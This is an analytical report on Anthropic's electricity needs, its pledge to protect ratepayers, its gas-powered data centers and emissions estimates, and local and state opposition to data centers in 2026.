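Anthropic contrasts the US with China, which added over 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024. The US added roughly a tenth as much, excluding storage. In its post introducing the report, Anthropic described the 400 GW as part of China "rapidly building energy infrastructure for AI".

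That description is misleading, because new power plants in China supply the whole economy. Much of the new capacity was also solar and wind, which on average generate far less than their full capacity. Anthropic's source for the figure was a Climate Energy Finance report about that year's record additions of both.

Suppose, for illustration, that solar and wind made up 350 of the 400 GW and averaged 15 percent of capacity, while the other 50 GW averaged 50 percent. The new plants would then generate about 680 TWh a year, equivalent to a steady 78 GW. That is about a fifth of 400 GW, but still more than Berkeley Lab expects all US data centers to use in 2030. Developers in the US also build a lot of solar, so the same correction would lower the American figure too, and China's lead could remain close to ten to one.

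China's lead in electricity hasn't given it a lead in AI computing. EPRI cites a dataset of AI supercomputers in which the US has 75 percent of the computing performance, and notes that the US restricts China's access to the best chips. Alibaba's Zhangbei, the only Chinese site in Epoch AI's comparison of large data centers, had less than a third of New Carlisle's computing power in January 2026. Epoch AI looked for the largest Chinese sites, but its data cover only about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, so it may have missed some.

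The comparison shows that China could power a great many AI chips if it obtained them. It is weaker evidence that the US is losing now because it lacks electricity.

### Does the US need 50 gigawatts?

A demand forecast estimates how much power companies will use if they can get it. To claim that the country needs that much power, one must also explain why it would suffer with less. Anthropic moves from demand to need by saying that the US "must" keep pace with global AI growth to remain at the frontier. Its training forecast is also conditional, because Anthropic expected to use the 2 GW and 5 GW sites "if the United States unlocks its energy sector's potential". A company's plans to use power that the government helps provide can't show that the government needs to provide it.

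"Keeping pace" is also vague. Anthropic used the US share of power for *all* data centers, which is almost half. But the US has 75 percent of AI computing performance in the dataset EPRI cites, and keeping that share of AI capacity would require 88 GW under RAND's forecast. American companies also account for so much of the world's growth that slower building in the US would reduce the global total the US is supposed to match.

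A country could lose some of its share and still have the best models. Frontier training matters most for that, and on EPRI's figures it would need far less than 50 GW in 2028. Anthropic could reply that revenue from inference pays for training, and that a company that can't serve its customers will eventually fall behind. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't show that all the inference must happen in the US or that staying ahead takes 50 GW.

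Someone who rejects the premise can still accept the forecast. Utilities would still have to prepare for the demand, and the government might want to help for the sake of jobs or cheaper AI. But if the premise is wrong, a shortage would mean slower growth and more expensive AI services, not the loss of national leadership. Officials would have to weigh those effects against the interests of other electricity customers and people who live near the sites, and they would have much less reason to override state regulators to meet a 2028 deadline.

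## What does the promise to protect electricity customers cover?

Rapid construction can raise other people's electricity bills. On 11 February 2026, Anthropic promised to cover the increases its own data centers cause. The promise goes further in one respect than the pledge its main rivals later signed at the White House. But it doesn't clearly apply to the computing capacity Anthropic leases, and outsiders can't easily check whether the company keeps it.

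### How a data center raises other people's bills

Under ordinary rates, a utility spreads much of the cost of a data center's new lines and substations across all its customers. Suppose the equipment costs $500 million and the utility recovers this over ten years, at $50 million a year ignoring interest. A data center that uses a fifth of the utility's power might pay a fifth of the cost, or $10 million a year. If a million households paid the other $40 million, each would pay $40 a year for equipment they didn't need.

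The other effect comes through the wholesale market, where in many regions the most expensive power plant needed at a given moment sets the price for everyone. Suppose a new data center forces a costlier plant to run, and the average price rises from $40 to $42 per megawatt-hour. If the region's other customers use 50 million megawatt-hours a year, they pay $100 million more, or $20 for a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours. This happens even if the data center pays in full for its own electricity.

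A data center can also lower other customers' bills. Utilities have large fixed costs, and a big customer that pays more than it costs to serve helps cover them, so everyone else pays less. In *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, written for the Brookings Institution, Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) say the industry's supporters expected this as recently as mid-2025, but most people now accept that bills will probably rise unless someone intervenes. They cite a projection by the consultancy ICF that residential rates will rise 15 to 40 percent by 2030 without new rate structures for data centers.

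It is harder to say how much data centers have added to bills so far. The average household bill rose nearly 10 percent in 2025, according to WSFL's *Amid rising power bills, Anthropic vows to cover costs*, but the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy attributes rising bills to several causes. Willison, in *Covering electricity price increases from our data centers*, quotes a Bloomberg analysis that found that wholesale prices rose by as much as 267 percent over five years in areas near data centers. The wholesale price is only part of what a household pays.

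### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic says it will pay for 100 percent of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, including the share that other customers would normally pay. In the first example, it would pay the whole $50 million a year. But it plans to pay through higher monthly charges, so if the data center closed after four years, the utility would still have to recover $300 million from someone. A contract could make Anthropic responsible for that amount, but the pledge doesn't commit it to signing one.

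To deal with the market effect, Anthropic will "work to" bring enough new generation online to match its data centers' needs. ARY News' *Anthropic to shoulder some costs* reports that the company means new supply, not credits or contracts with existing plants. This matters because a company that buys an existing plant's output leaves other customers to find their power elsewhere. But Anthropic sets no deadline and doesn't say whether the new supply must match its demand every hour or only over a year. A solar farm could produce as much as a data center uses in a year and still leave prices higher on winter evenings. President Biden's order on federal sites required hourly matching.

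Anthropic says that until the new plants are running, it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises prices, and will cover the increase. In the second example, it would owe other customers $100 million a year. Covering price increases is the most ambitious part of the pledge, and Anthropic might have to do it for years. According to The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge*, Jon Gordon of Advanced Energy United, an energy industry group, doubts that the companies that made similar promises at the White House can build power plants fast enough to keep them.

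Anthropic is also investing in systems that reduce its data centers' power use when demand peaks. This could help with both problems, because utilities size their equipment for the busiest hours and run their most expensive plants then. Anthropic doesn't say how much it will cut its use or how often. Its last commitment, to invest in local communities, covers jobs, water-efficient cooling and local partnerships, which may matter a lot to people who live nearby but don't lower electricity bills.

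### Which data centers the pledge covers

Anthropic makes these commitments directly only where it works with partners to develop data centers for its own use. A spokesperson gave The Register the examples of Mitchell County, Texas, and Niagara County, New York (*Anthropic says its datacenters won't spike your leccy bill*). Both sites are part of the $50 billion plan Anthropic announced in November 2025 with the data center developer Fluidstack. The spokesperson said Anthropic also had a data center in southeast Louisiana, but did not explicitly say that the pledge covered it.

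Anthropic said only that it was "exploring further ways" to address its effect on electricity prices where it leases capacity in existing data centers. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* still described this issue as unsettled in October. The gap in the promise is large because Anthropic was still renting its computing power from the biggest cloud companies that month, according to SMARTmania's *Anthropic varuje před vlastním vstupem na burzu*.

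If Anthropic leases servers that another company was using, the building's electricity use may hardly change, but the other company has to find servers elsewhere. It would be difficult to say which of them caused the resulting increase in electricity prices. This problem doesn't arise when a cloud company builds a new data center mainly for Anthropic. Amazon runs the New Carlisle site in Indiana for Anthropic, and the pledge doesn't make clear whether Amazon counts as a development partner or a landlord there.

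### Who calculates the payments, and who checks them?

To calculate how its data center affected prices, Anthropic has to estimate what electricity would have cost without it, which nobody can observe. In the second example, if an expert attributed $1 of the increase to the data center instead of $2, Anthropic would pay half as much. The pledge leaves the estimate to Anthropic, the utilities and unnamed experts. It includes no method and no role for a regulator or independent auditor. Customers of other utilities in several states may pay the same higher wholesale price, and the pledge doesn't explain how money would reach them.

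Households would struggle to check the payments on their own. Two researchers, Martin and Peskoe, examined nearly 50 regulatory proceedings involving utilities and data centers. Floodlight's *Power for data centers could come at ‘staggering’ cost to consumers* reports that many of the agreements they looked for were confidential. This confidentiality can hide both how much electricity a data center will use and what it will pay.

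The Verge noted that Anthropic gave no details of any agreements with energy companies when it announced the pledge. Anthropic promised updates, but by late November 2026 it doesn't appear to have published an agreement, an estimate of its effect on prices or a record of payment. There may be confidential agreements, and Anthropic would owe little for sites that weren't yet using much power.

Anthropic has a financial reason to keep its pledge. It refers to the pledge in its IPO prospectus and, SMARTmania reports, warns there that regulators could impose conditions or fees if they think its efforts to secure power burden other customers. That risk may put some pressure on Anthropic, but it gives households no right to a payment.

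### The other pledges

Microsoft and OpenAI had made similar commitments in January, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic promises to cover consumer electricity costs from new data center construction*. Politicians were also starting to propose mandatory measures. State senators in New York had introduced a bill to pause permits for new data centers, and Senator Chris Van Hollen was promoting a bill to make AI companies cover the costs of expansion. The day after Anthropic's announcement, Plautz (2026) reported in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* that the White House was drafting its own voluntary agreement.

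Seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge on 4 March. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. More than 200 utilities, developers, cooperatives and states joined in July. Moon's *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers* (2026) calls the pledge non-binding.

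Anthropic was not among the first seven signatories, and the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* page still didn't list it on 23 November. Neither Anthropic nor the White House seems to have explained why. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was unresolved in June, but doesn't connect the dispute to the pledge. Anthropic's leasing of much of its capacity doesn't convincingly explain its absence either, because OpenAI signed and also relies on data centers that other companies develop.

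The two pledges overlap, but each covers something that the other leaves out.

| | Anthropic's pledge | White House pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Grid upgrades | Pay 100 percent, through monthly charges | Pay for all upgrades the data centers require |
| New power | Work to add generation that matches the data centers' needs | Build, bring or buy new supply and pay its full cost |
| Higher prices until new plants are running | Estimate and cover them | No specific commitment |
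| Power ordered but not used | No commitment | Pay for it anyway |
| Times of high demand | Invest in ways to cut the data centers' own use | Offer backup generation when possible |

A company could pay for everything the White House pledge lists and still push up the market price of electricity while its new power plants were under construction. Anthropic's pledge protects customers better against that increase. If demand for AI falls short of expectations, the White House pledge is better, because the companies would have to keep paying for power plants and lines built for them. Klaus and MacCarthy cite an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that as much as half of the large data center capacity announced for 2026 might never be built.

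Anthropic didn't sign the White House pledge, but Amazon and xAI, which both supply it with computing power, did. The pledge therefore applies at sites where Anthropic has made no firm promise. Fluidstack didn't sign, so customers near the Texas and New York sites depend more on Anthropic's own pledge.

### Do the pledges need enforcement?

Klaus and MacCarthy think the White House pledge is a workable basis for protecting customers, but they are concerned that a promise alone doesn't change anyone's bill. State utility commissions decide how utilities divide costs among customers, and until a commission approves separate rates for data centers, ordinary rates will keep spreading the cost of serving them among all customers. Klaus and MacCarthy want state legislatures to require separate rates, and suggest that an independent body write a model tariff (a schedule of rates and conditions)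 for commissions to adapt. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, but the two say this didn't influence their findings.

On its page about the pledge, the White House acknowledges that the *Wall Street Journal* and others doubted anyone could enforce it, because state regulators and the companies that buy and sell electricity determine prices. The White House says all of these parties have now made commitments. But the pledge is voluntary, and adding signatures doesn't make it binding. The 23 governors who signed agreed to implement its principles only "to the greatest extent possible" (White House, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026).

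Some of the companies have also signed contracts, which are a stronger reply because a utility can enforce them. According to the White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026), the utility company NiSource's deals with Amazon and Alphabet will return at least $1.4 billion to customers in Indiana over 15 years, and Meta will pay the full cost of connecting its data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana. The savings are projections from an administration that wants to promote the pledge, and none of the deals it lists names Anthropic.

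Utilities seem to see the value of binding terms. In the White House's *President Trump Unites Industry and State Leaders to Protect American Ratepayers* (2026), Vincent Sorgi, who runs the utility company PPL, welcomed the pledge but pointed to his company's "regulator-approved, enforceable tariffs". Such tariffs are close to what Klaus and MacCarthy want. Anthropic agreed in its pledge that "company-level action isn't enough", but it then repeated its requests for faster construction and didn't ask for binding rules on who pays.

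Some states have adopted such rules anyway. In November 2025, Virginia's utility commission created a separate class for customers that demand at least 25 megawatts. These customers must sign contracts for at least 14 years. Even if they use less power than they contracted for, they must pay at least 85 percent of their contracted transmission and distribution costs and 60 percent of generation costs. Under such a contract, the data center that closed after four years would still owe most of the remaining $300 million. Ohio requires large customers to reimburse utilities for everything the utilities build to serve them.

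Texas makes data centers pay up front to connect, so part of Anthropic's first commitment is also a legal obligation at its Texas site. But legislators there rejected a requirement for separate rates, and a bill in Georgia to stop utilities from passing data centers' costs to other customers failed this year. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, wants to reserve a tax exemption for data centers that meet state standards, which include paying the full cost of new generation built for them. The state expects the exemption to be worth more than $517 million a year by 2030–31.

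Federal rules are less advanced. On 18 June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity markets, ordered six regional grid operators to defend or revise their rules for connecting large customers. Members of both parties introduced a Ratepayer Protection Act in the House that month, and Patel (2026), in *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*, reported further progress in Congress in July. Klaus and MacCarthy welcome the federal interest but don't expect it to solve the problem, because states have authority over the rates households pay.

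The state rules that Klaus and MacCarthy describe deal mainly with the cost of new equipment and the risk that a data center leaves early. None of them makes a data center compensate other customers for a higher wholesale price. People near Anthropic's sites have only the company's promise to protect them from that increase.

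## What powers Anthropic's data centers, and how much do they pollute?

Anthropic's pledge on electricity prices doesn't cover pollution. Natural gas will probably supply most of the extra electricity its US data centers need over the next few years, and Anthropic has warned investors that the company depends on gas. The most detailed public estimate is that powering these data centers could emit 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028. The true figure could be little more than half that, and is hard to narrow down because Anthropic publishes so little about its energy use.

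### From $50 billion to 15 gigawatts

Anthropic used to rent nearly all its computing power, mainly from Amazon and Google. In November 2025, it announced that it would spend $50 billion on data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a London company. Anthropic said the buildings would be designed for its own work and start running during 2026. It chose Fluidstack partly because the company could deliver "gigawatts of power" quickly. But Anthropic didn't say what would generate the power, as WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025) pointed out.

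Anthropic said it needed the new sites both to serve business customers and to keep its research at the frontier. In May 2026, mostly to serve customers, it also agreed to rent capacity at Colossus, the Memphis data center built by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The site reportedly holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic's SpaceX compute deal comes as AI data center backlash grows*). Anthropic said the extra capacity would help paying subscribers who had complained about usage limits.

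Anthropic's deal with SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two computer clusters until May 2029, though either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites SpaceX's prospectus for these terms. It also lists a smaller but longer deal, in which the data center company TeraWulf will lease Anthropic about 401 megawatts in Kentucky for 20 years, starting in 2027 and 2028.

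By October 2026, Anthropic had contracts for 15 GW of computing capacity, according to a report by The Information cited by the Better Data Center Project. That is probably at least as much as all US AI data centers had at the start of the year. Anthropic doesn't appear to have confirmed the total, and much of this capacity doesn't exist yet. The Better Data Center Project could match only 5.9 to 9.6 GW to particular sites, so at least 5 GW has no publicly known location, and outsiders can't tell what will power it.

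### Why the Memphis deal drew criticism

Colossus runs largely on gas turbines next to the data center. Memphis residents were protesting against the turbines long before Anthropic arrived, including at a rally before an April 2025 public meeting on the project. Several nonprofits have since brought a legal complaint accusing the company of worsening the city's air, according to Clubic's *Anthropic, l'IA "responsable"*.

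The dispute is partly about permits. Emails between xAI and regulators appear to show that the company added more than 500 megawatts of turbines in a matter of weeks, without permits, at Colossus 2, its second Memphis-area site. Joshi, a persistent critic of the industry who used to work in wind power, calls this illegal in *Why Anthropic’s ultra-dirty deal shouldn’t surprise you at all*. He describes the first site as notorious for polluting a Black community.

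There is now a 30-megawatt solar farm beside the first site, but Joshi calculates that it would supply less than 2 percent of the 2.9 terawatt-hours the data center uses in a year.

The first Colossus site was already running when Anthropic rented it, which partly limits how much pollution the rental added, but the deal may still have increased pollution elsewhere. xAI still needs computing power for its chatbot, Grok, which Joshi expected it to run at the second site. If Anthropic's arrival pushed xAI's work there, it also increased the need for the turbines that xAI was adding. Anthropic's payments of $15 billion a year also help SpaceX expand.

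The deal also fits poorly with Anthropic's main argument for building at the frontier, that some safety research requires the most capable models. Higher usage limits for subscribers don't directly serve that research. They may help fund it, but so may almost anything else that earns Anthropic money.

### What Anthropic told investors about gas

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026. Its warnings about gas are specific enough to be informative, even though companies tend to list every conceivable business risk in these documents to warn investors.

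SMARTmania reports that data centers in some regions where Anthropic has contracted for computing power rely on dedicated on-site gas plants. Some planned data centers will too, according to Infobae's *Anthropic admite que depende del gas natural* (2026). Anthropic expects cloud companies and other AI developers to compete with it for gas and pipeline space, which could raise gas prices. It warns that without a secure supply of gas and the necessary pipelines, some projects could be delayed or never go ahead.

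Anthropic also describes competition for electricity, and for sites with enough of it, as intense. Burning gas on site to generate power is one way to avoid the wait for a grid connection. In Texas, where Anthropic notes that the authorities can cut back or disconnect large electricity users in a crisis, a data center with its own power plant could presumably also keep running.

Anthropic tells investors that New York State has paused permits for large new data centers. On-site power does not solve this problem, though the pause may not affect sites that already have permits. Most of Anthropic's data centers are in the US, and the company says it is expanding abroad partly to depend less on one country, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*.

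The prospectus describes climate change mainly as a cost to Anthropic, since data centers need more electricity and water for cooling in hotter weather. Raimonde notes that SpaceX's original filing didn't mention climate change. But Blaine Townsend of the investment firm Bailard told her he wants AI companies to provide "a real accounting" of their environmental effects, beyond risk warnings that protect them from lawsuits.

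### The $3.4 billion generator deal

Two weeks after the prospectus came out, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had bought gas generators itself. The company had agreed in late September to pay OnePWR Solutions, an equipment supplier in San Antonio, about $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of them, according to CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and neither company responded to its questions.

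OnePWR had ordered the equipment from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic took over the orders and the engineering and construction work needed to install the machines. This saved it a lot of time. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* reports that US deliveries now take six years on average. Worldwide turbine orders exceed 100 GW, while manufacturers can make an estimated 60 to 70 GW.

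Some reports call the machines turbines and others call them engines. The News International's *Anthropic secures major generator deal for AI data centers* notes that the original report didn't say which data centers they would power, so their location is also unknown. These details matter because the amount of pollution depends on the type of machine and its emission controls, and the harm depends on how many people live nearby.

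The purchase is somewhat inconsistent with *Build AI in America*, in which Anthropic suggested that solar, batteries and geothermal might be the most economical choices for training sites. But Joshi points out that the same report also proposed "notional targets for natural gas projects". Anthropic may still believe that other sources would be cheaper over a plant's lifetime and have bought gas because it was available sooner.

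Anthropic's rivals are doing much the same. Clubic reports that SpaceX bought about $2 billion of mobile gas turbines earlier in the year. Crusoe, which is developing OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, acquired 29 turbines that could generate up to 986 megawatts. But Grist reports that the Anthropic deal is the largest known purchase of its kind by an AI lab. Shakeel Hashim, founder of the AI publication Transformer, called it "pretty grim".

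Gas equipment can run for decades. Some of Anthropic's infrastructure commitments last until 2045, according to International Business Times UK, so equipment bought to get through a shortage in 2027 could still be running long afterward. Charlie Cray of Greenpeace told Grist that companies shouldn't build gas-powered data centers without a timeline for replacing the gas, and Anthropic hasn't published one.

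### Where the estimate of 32 million tonnes comes from

Anthropic doesn't report its emissions, so the Better Data Center Project estimated them from its known contracts. It put the company's emissions from electricity in 2028 at 32 million tonnes of CO2, within a range of 17 to 38 million. (The figures include small amounts of other greenhouse gases, converted to the equivalent amount of CO2.)

The calculation has three parts:

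- **Capacity.** The project counts only the contracts that it could match to specific data centers, up to 9.6 GW, and expects all of it to be running in 2028.
- **Average use.** Data centers rarely draw their full power all year, and they need different amounts of cooling. The project gives this as the reason for its wide range.
- **Emissions per unit of electricity.** The project estimates 1,033 to 1,076 pounds of CO2 per megawatt-hour. The average for the US grid is 767 pounds.

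These figures are consistent with one another. Data centers drawing 9.6 GW all year, their full power, would use about 84 terawatt-hours (TWh). At the project's emission rates, that would produce 39 to 41 million tonnes. The estimate of 32 million tonnes implies that the data centers use about 80 percent of their capacity on average.

That is quite high. Berkeley Lab assumed that data centers use only half the capacity of their grid connections, although AI data centers probably use more than most. The table shows how much the answer depends on this and other assumptions. Every row except the last uses the middle of the project's range of emission rates.

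| Capacity | Average use | Emission rate | CO2 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 GW | 100% | Project's estimate | 40 million tonnes |
| 9.6 GW | 80% | Project's estimate | 32 million tonnes |
| 9.6 GW | 50% | Project's estimate | 20 million tonnes |
| 5.9 GW | 80% | Project's estimate | 20 million tonnes |
| 9.6 GW | 80% | US grid average | 23 million tonnes |

Delays would also lower the 2028 total, and developers often finish data centers late. But the estimate leaves out the 5 GW or more that the project couldn't match to a site, some of which may be running by then.

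### Is it fair to assume that fossil fuels meet the new demand?

The emission rate depends on the most debatable assumption. The Better Data Center Project expects about a quarter of Anthropic's contracted power, or 2.5 GW, to come from gas plants at the data centers. For the rest, it considers which power plants would produce more electricity because Anthropic's data centers had joined the grid. Analysts call these plants marginal generators.

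Wind and solar farms can't increase their output when a data center starts up, because the weather limits how much they can produce, and nuclear plants usually run near full power already. Grid operators therefore turn up gas and coal plants that have spare capacity. The project concludes that about 87 percent of Anthropic's power in 2028 will come from gas and 11 percent from coal. It doesn't count wind and solar farms already on the grid toward Anthropic's power, since other customers would have used their electricity anyway.

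This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of new demand over a year or two, but it works less well over longer periods because utilities respond to demand by building power plants. If a utility builds solar farms and batteries to supply a new data center, some of the extra electricity will be clean even if Anthropic never signs a contract for it. The project would probably reply that developers are also planning about 200 GW of new fossil plants for the grid, largely because of data centers.

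Independent research suggests that Anthropic's emission rate isn't extreme. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 403 very large US data centers used 68 to 99 TWh of electricity and caused 37 to 54 million tonnes of CO2 over the year to April 2025. That is about 1,200 pounds per megawatt-hour, somewhat more than the project's figure for Anthropic.

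At 80 percent use, Anthropic's 9.6 GW would consume about 67 TWh in 2028, close to the same study's low estimate for all 403 data centers. That is about a seventh of the electricity that Berkeley Lab expects all US data centers to use that year. This is a lot for one company, but it doesn't seem impossible for a developer with 15 GW under contract.

The project's comparisons with other technology companies are weaker. It says that Anthropic's emissions in 2028 could exceed those of Google, Microsoft and Meta combined in 2025. The three companies' emissions total 32.9 million tonnes, slightly more than the central estimate for Anthropic, so the claim holds only in the upper part of the range. It also compares a projection with figures from three years earlier, during a period of very fast growth.

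The methods also differ. The other companies' figures are "location-based", meaning the electricity a company buys multiplied by the *average* emissions rate of the grids that supply it. For Anthropic, the project uses the emissions rate of marginal generators, which usually gives a higher number. Applying the US average to all of Anthropic's electricity would reduce the central estimate to about 23 million tonnes. That is probably too low, because the quarter generated on site will come from gas, and the project finds that Anthropic's data centers are in areas where the grid runs mainly on gas and coal.

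If all 1.7 GW of generators from OnePWR ran at full power all year, they would emit about 7 million tonnes at the project's average rate. But some of them could be intended for sites where the project has already counted on-site gas, so the total may already include some of these emissions.

### Does Anthropic pollute the air more than xAI?

Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a power plant emits it. Nitrogen oxides and fine particles are the more immediate worry for people who live nearby, because they can damage the lungs. A company could emit less carbon than a rival and still do more harm to its neighbors' health.

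On-site gas plants often pollute more per unit of electricity than the large plants that supply the grid. The Better Data Center Project found that engines and "simple cycle" turbines make up 80 percent of the on-site capacity planned for Anthropic. A modern "combined cycle" plant uses the hot exhaust from its turbine to make steam, which drives a second turbine. A simple cycle plant lets that heat escape, so it burns more gas to produce the same electricity. Developers often accept this because simpler equipment is quicker to obtain.

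On 9 November, Climate Power claimed, based on its own Data Center Air Pollution Tracker, that Anthropic now had a bigger "air pollution footprint" than Musk's company. Lori Lodes, the group's president, said that Anthropic had been one of the cleaner companies when the tracking began.

The claim may be true, but Climate Power's statement doesn't include enough information to judge it. In the statement, the group doesn't specify which pollutants the tracker counts or whether it includes unbuilt data centers. Nor does the group specify whether pollution from the Memphis turbines counts toward SpaceX, which owns the site, or Anthropic, which rents part of it, a choice that could change the ranking. Climate Power is a campaign group that wants to discourage data centers from using coal and gas, and it published the claim just before Anthropic's shares went on sale.

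Anthropic's computing power is spread across many more places than Colossus's, so its total pollution could be higher even if the pollution in any one neighborhood was lower. Regulators can judge local pollution only by looking at individual sites.

### What Anthropic says, and what it has bought

Anthropic has said little in response to these criticisms. It didn't reply to Grist about its climate impact. Joshi writes that when journalists asked about its energy use, Anthropic referred them to a blog post that he considers misleading about technology companies' emissions.

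Anthropic says on its policy page that it is working to add geothermal, wind, solar and newer technologies to its energy mix. As of November 2026, the Better Data Center Project had found public commitments to renewable power only in Norway and Canada, and none in the US. Anthropic may be negotiating deals that it hasn't announced. According to the technology site OraCore, it has hired people who worked on clean energy for Google's and Meta's data centers. This suggests that it is at least preparing to buy more clean power.

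Contracts for cleaner power could reduce pollution if they paid for new plants, whose output would displace some of the gas and coal that the project attributes to the company.

In June, Anthropic joined other large companies in supporting carbon removal, which means taking CO2 out of the air and storing it. This is unlikely to cancel out much of its pollution soon. OraCore reports that removal credits can cost hundreds of dollars each, and a credit normally represents one tonne. At $300 a tonne, removing 32 million tonnes would cost $9.6 billion every year, nearly three times the reported price of the OnePWR generators. Carbon removal also would not reduce the nitrogen oxides and particles near the sites.

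Anthropic could settle many of these questions by publishing its emissions. Grist reports that the research firm Integrum ESG compared 15 companies in the AI supply chain and found that all but Anthropic and SpaceX disclosed both their direct emissions and those from the energy they buy. Even these standard figures might miss much of the pollution, because a company that rents servers can often leave the emissions from their electricity for the owner to report. A useful report from Anthropic would have to cover the data centers it leases, including how much electricity each one uses and what generates it.

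## What do data center opponents object to, and how do they see these developers?

Pollution is one of many complaints that made data centers an issue in the November 2026 elections. Opponents talk mostly about local effects, such as higher electricity bills and the use of scarce water, though some also fear AI itself. They rarely distinguish Anthropic or OpenAI from other technology companies. But in 2025 Anthropic asked the federal government for changes that would weaken the zoning hearings and state reviews that opponents use to stop projects.

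### How large is the opposition?

Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March 2026, according to *Q1 2026* (2026) by Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. The figure for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the pace slowed to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, but the total for the first half of 2026 was still higher than for all of 2025.

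These figures probably exaggerate how much construction the opposition has prevented, because they combine delays with cancellations and include some projects that might not have been built anyway. The Associated Press' *Governors' Races are Being Increasingly Buffeted by The Toxic Politics* (2026) quotes Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complaining about developers who push dozens of projects without the money, power or customers to build them.

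The number of organized opposition groups doubled to 833 in early 2026, according to Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash*. Teirstein and Yoder's *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* reports that the groups are active in 49 states and oppose some 1,500 planned data centers.

More than 100 local communities had adopted moratoriums by March. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban early in the year, and in July New York became the first state to impose a moratorium. In September, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's environmental agency to halt data center permits until the grid operator finishes an audit, although the agency reportedly kept issuing some. Anthropic is developing its own data centers with Fluidstack in Texas and New York.

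Several governors elected in November want to go further. The Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) cites a Data Center Watch count showing that 12 of 34 winning candidates for governor support bans or moratoriums. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* counts nine states where the governor or governor-elect has promised or already imposed a pause. Those states have 158.6 GW of planned capacity, more than half of it in Texas.

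| State | Governor or governor-elect | Position |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Kathy Hochul | One-year pause for data centers of at least 50 megawatts, announced in July |
| Texas | Gina Hinojosa | Moratorium until the state passes laws to protect residents |
| Ohio | Amy Acton | "Conditional moratorium" until data centers use union labor, pay all their utility costs and bring their own energy |
| Georgia | Keisha Lance Bottoms | Pause on all new construction |
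| Wisconsin | David Crowley | Moratorium, which he first opposed, and an end to the sales tax exemption |

Cleanview stresses that these are pauses rather than bans, and most would last until new rules are ready. Writing those rules could take a while in Texas, where Republicans still control the state Senate, and in Ohio, where they control both chambers. Arizona may follow. Its attorney general has called for a moratorium, and Democrats, who will control the whole state government, plan to take it up in January, according to Boan in *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027*.

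### What the polls asked

Platformer reports the Gallup poll in the table below, and WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports the three New York polls. CNN's Jake Tapper cited the Texas figures when he interviewed Hinojosa, according to Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says 'Communities' Should Decide* (2026).

| Poll (2026) | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
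|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May | Americans | A data center in their area | 71% somewhat or strongly opposed |
| Siena, August | New York voters | Hochul's moratorium | Supported 2 to 1 |
| Siena, September | New York voters | A data center near their part of the state after the moratorium ends | 63% wouldn't want one |
| Quinnipiac, October | Likely New York voters | Most important issue in the governor's race | Economy 22%, cost of living 19%, data centers 2% |
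| CNN, November | Texas voters | Data centers in their communities | 75% opposed, 25% in favor |

Gallup and CNN asked people about their own areas, so their polls don't measure how many people want fewer data centers nationwide. Gallup also found that 53 percent would oppose a nuclear power plant nearby. Some of the resistance is presumably the usual reluctance to live near anything large and industrial, but data centers provoke more opposition than nuclear plants. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont claims that most Americans want a moratorium. The Siena result suggests that most New York voters do, but the Gallup poll doesn't show that most Americans do.

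Opposition to data centers is bipartisan. Gallup found that 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans opposed a local data center. Teirstein and Yoder cite survey data in which 53 percent of conservative Republicans objected, compared with 44 percent of moderate Republicans.

Few people vote mainly on data centers, according to the Quinnipiac poll. Campaigns still spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and candidates often tied data centers to the cost of living, according to the Associated Press. A voter who worries about electricity bills may therefore care about data centers but still tell a pollster that the economy comes first.

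### Why people object

Most of the complaints are about local effects:

- **Bills and taxes.** Residents fear higher electricity prices, and many resent the tax breaks that states give developers. The Texas exemption costs more than $1 billion a year.
- **Water.** Clayton Tucker, who won the race for Texas agriculture commissioner, told the Associated Press that ranchers everywhere brought up their shrinking water supplies. Platformer considers complaints about water "often overstated", though a modest national total can still matter a great deal in a dry county.
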